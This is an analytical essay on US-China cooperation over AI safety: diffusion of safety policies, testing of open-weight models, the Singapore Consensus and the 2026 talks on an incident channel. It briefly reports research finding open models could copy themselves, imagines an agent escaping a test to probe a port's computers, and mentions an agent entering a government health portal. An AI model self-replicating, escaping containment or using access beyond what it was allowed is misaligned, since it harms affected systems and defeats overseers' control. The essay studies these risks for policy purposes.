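Jeffrey Ding concluded from the history of nuclear locks that a simple idea can spread by description, while a complex device may require engineers to work side by side. The first principle in the companion report to the Singapore Consensus, "least privilege", is simple enough for an engineer in Beijing to apply after reading one sentence: give an agent only the access its task needs. Test software also spreads easily, since anyone can download Inspect, which the UK's AI Security Institute developed, or Singapore's Project Moonshot (unrelated to the Chinese developer Moonshot).

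Test methods that are easy to copy have drawbacks. Telling a model to "think step by step" improves its performance on many tasks. Testers need such prompts to find out what a model can do at its best, but a developer can also use them to improve its product. Published test questions can also end up in a model's training data, and the model can then pass without being any safer.

Filtering dangerous material out of a model's training data is an intermediate case. Casper and Mindermann say careful filtering is currently the hardest safeguard to remove after a model's release, which makes it especially useful for China's open-weight developers. The idea is easy to explain, but the filter itself is more sensitive, because a terrorist could use a detailed list of the virology papers to remove as a reading list.

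Looking for hidden deception in a frontier model usually requires both access to the model and people who know how its developer trained it. The American and British AI safety institutes had early access when they jointly tested OpenAI's o1 in 2024, but their countries are close allies. The American and Chinese governments do not seem to have run a comparable test together.

Open weights make it easier for the US to help China find safety problems than the reverse. American testers can download a Chinese model, find its faults and publish them without revealing anything about American models. Chinese testers cannot examine the inside of Claude or GPT in the same way. The US government tested DeepSeek and Z.ai models like this, and criticism of this kind may have led Moonshot to limit its model's help with hacking. This kind of help depends more on whether a rival releases its weights than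 on whether it trusts the testers, but publishing a model's weaknesses also reveals them to attackers.

### Who has borrowed from whom?

The most informative example is the spread of safety policies from American companies to DeepSeek. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied the safeguards a model would need to its dangerous abilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published their own. Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory produced a similar framework in 2025, and DeepSeek drew on it for its policy of December 2026. The idea took just over three years to reach a leading Chinese developer, and the last step was between Chinese organizations.

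Chinese researchers also build on Western methods and improve them. In 2023 a team at Peking University published Safe RLHF, a version of reinforcement learning from human feedback that scores helpfulness and harm separately. Developers can then limit harm instead of letting a very helpful answer make up for a dangerous one. In 2024 Pan Xudong and his colleagues at Fudan University studied self-replication, a danger American laboratories were already testing for, and reported that open models from Meta and Alibaba could copy themselves.

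Cooperation between researchers is common. Bucknall and colleagues report that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers, and has stayed ahead since, though their figures exclude 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete. Americans still wrote most of their safety papers without a foreign co-author. Co-authorship also only measures what academics do, which may be quite different from what companies put into their products.

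There is less evidence of American companies or agencies adopting Chinese safety methods. Bucknall and colleagues cite Safe RLHF, but a citation does not mean that anyone in America uses the method. Their main example of a Chinese contribution, deep residual networks, concerns capability. A team at Microsoft's Beijing research laboratory introduced these networks in 2015, making much larger neural networks practical to train.

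### What does China's part in the joint reports amount to?

The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the Canadian AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews the evidence on what advanced AI can do, how it might cause harm and how developers could prevent that harm. The interim edition of May 2024 involved 30 countries, including China and the United States. China also backed the 2026 edition, but the United States withheld its support. A Chinese official who wants money for safety tests can therefore quote a document that China's government has backed, which is easier than quoting an American company. An American official can still make the same argument, but it is now weaker.

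The Singapore Consensus is narrower, since it sets priorities for research. Chinese participants had prominent roles in it. Five of its 14 steering committee members work at Chinese institutions, and a researcher at Concordia AI was one of its three lead writers. The contributors include two people from CAICT and employees of Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance and Ant Group.

The list also includes nobody from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai, which make some of China's strongest models, and nobody from the CAC or the US government's testing centre. Casper and Mindermann describe the Consensus as "not a policy document", and neither government has promised anything by letting its scientists attend.

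The Consensus is most likely to affect Chinese policy through people who have a role in both. Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory sits on the steering committee and also chairs TC260's working group on AI safety standards. He can take an idea from a meeting in Singapore to a drafting session in Beijing without anyone having to negotiate. It will be easier to judge whether he has done so when the working group publishes its standards.

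Joint reports can become vague because every participant has to accept the wording, and Bucknall and colleagues warn that governments may push for reports that serve national interests. The Singapore Consensus seems to have mostly avoided these problems. It treats misuse of open-weight models as a shared international problem and describes their safeguards as relatively easy to remove, even though its contributors included an employee of Alibaba, which releases such models.

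### How would an incident channel help?

Suppose an American agent escapes from a test and begins probing the computers of a port in Shanghai. Chinese officials see an attack from American servers. If Washington can reach them within minutes, it can explain that a test went wrong, but Beijing has little reason to believe this because a real attacker would say the same thing. A better message would include the servers' addresses and instructions for blocking the agent, which an attacker would not want to give away.

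A state that receives notice of an AI incident gains time to defend itself, but the sender has to admit an embarrassing failure and reveal something about what its model can do, so each government will be tempted to report late or not at all. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) cites Christopher LaRoche's argument that Washington and Beijing lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common idea of how to respond, which could lead one of them to mistake a technical accident for an attack. An agreed definition of an incident would help them set criteria for giving notice.

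A warning channel between governments could also speed up adoption of safety measures at home. A government can't pass on a warning until the company involved reports the incident, so a government that wants the channel to work has a reason to make its developers report quickly. OpenAI, for example, took about three months to tell Australia that one of its AI agents had entered a government health portal.

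### What did the 2026 talks settle?

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. In Beijing in May, they discussed AI guardrails but signed nothing (Stan 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*).

Talks between officials followed in September. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and that the United States proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) notes that China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations. The Biden administration had already held an AI dialogue with China in Geneva in 2024. Attaching the dialogue to trade talks gives it regular meetings and senior officials. It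 also means that AI safety is discussed alongside tariffs and chips, and either side may be tempted to trade it for something else.

As the September summit in Washington ended, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that it had produced no formal AI agreement. Late that night the White House announced a continuing dialogue and an incident channel, and China published its own version the next day. The two texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the American one replaces "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that according to the White House both sides had agreed to use the new term, but Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) uses "AI" throughout. If the governments give different accounts of what to call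 the technology, their agreement on vaguer matters deserves some doubt.

Both texts say the channel should exist, but neither government has said publicly who will staff it, which incidents count or what should happen after a warning. Bessent also expected the talks to cover pre-release checks on advanced systems and human authority over important decisions, but EconoTimes notes that China's summary did not list these subjects.

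In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails", then admitted that they had not defined "minimum". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that three days earlier Washington had announced tighter restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. On the day of the meeting, Trump also rejected strong regulation of AI, saying, "Frankly, I won't allow that."

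| 2026 | What happened | What exists in writing |
|---|---|---|
| May | Trump and Xi discuss AI guardrails in Beijing | Nothing signed |
| September | The governments agree on a dialogue and an incident channel | Separate announcements with matching terms |
| 16 November | The United States tightens chip restrictions | An American measure |
| 19 November | Trump describes "minimum guardrails" | Nothing beyond his account in an interview |
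| 20 November | Bessent describes an understanding on humans in military decisions | Nothing beyond his account in an interview |

Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen, but EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reports no new agreement on advanced technology.

Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, in which states recognise a shared view or pursue a goal separately, from collaboration, in which they do the work together. The 2026 talks have produced some coordination and a plan for one small piece of collaboration. Neither government seems to have changed its rules for its own developers as a result. The channel is still the most useful outcome, because officials can build it without agreeing on anything else. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications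 (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). Officials would need both the channel and these communications if an AI accident looked like an attack.

### Would anyone take safety advice from an adversary?

A government has good reason to distrust a rival that recommends caution, because the rival gains if the advice slows the government down. Beijing has dismissed an American proposal for a slowdown as fearmongering. In September 2026 Trump told the United Nations that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Pakistan, a founding member of the AI cooperation organisation that China launched in July 2026, also warned the Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology".

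Such advice can also hurt the people in the rival country who already agree with it. A scientist in Beijing who argues for slower releases is less persuasive if a colleague can point out that Washington wants the same thing and has just restricted China's access to chips. Washington's advice might then delay a measure that China would otherwise have adopted.

Neutral scientists and private talks avoid some of this. Singapore can invite Chinese and American researchers without either group seeming to give in to the other, and a Chinese official can say that he got an idea from Zhou Bowen rather than from Anthropic. Private talks can also continue despite hostile speeches. Bessent was proposing an incident channel to China in the same week that Trump attacked global controls at the United Nations.

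The influence of neutral scientists is easy to exaggerate. Roytburg observes that when Xi spoke at the White House of keeping AI "under human control", he repeated almost word for word what Bengio and others had told the Security Council a day earlier. That is poor evidence that they influenced him, because Beijing had used the phrase since 2023. People can also disagree about who is neutral. A suspicious official in Beijing could dismiss the Singapore Consensus because its contributors include employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. And nobody can publicly hold a government to advice it received in private.

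Trust matters much less when the recipient can check the advice. A Chinese engineer who reads an American paper on stop controls can build such a control, order an agent to stop and see whether it does, whatever the American's motives for writing the paper. Advice to delay a powerful model is much harder to check, because its value depends on a danger that may not have appeared yet and on whether the adviser is delaying too. EconoTimes reports that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution would start with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive. That is a sensible start because each side can test what it receives before having to trust the other's motives.
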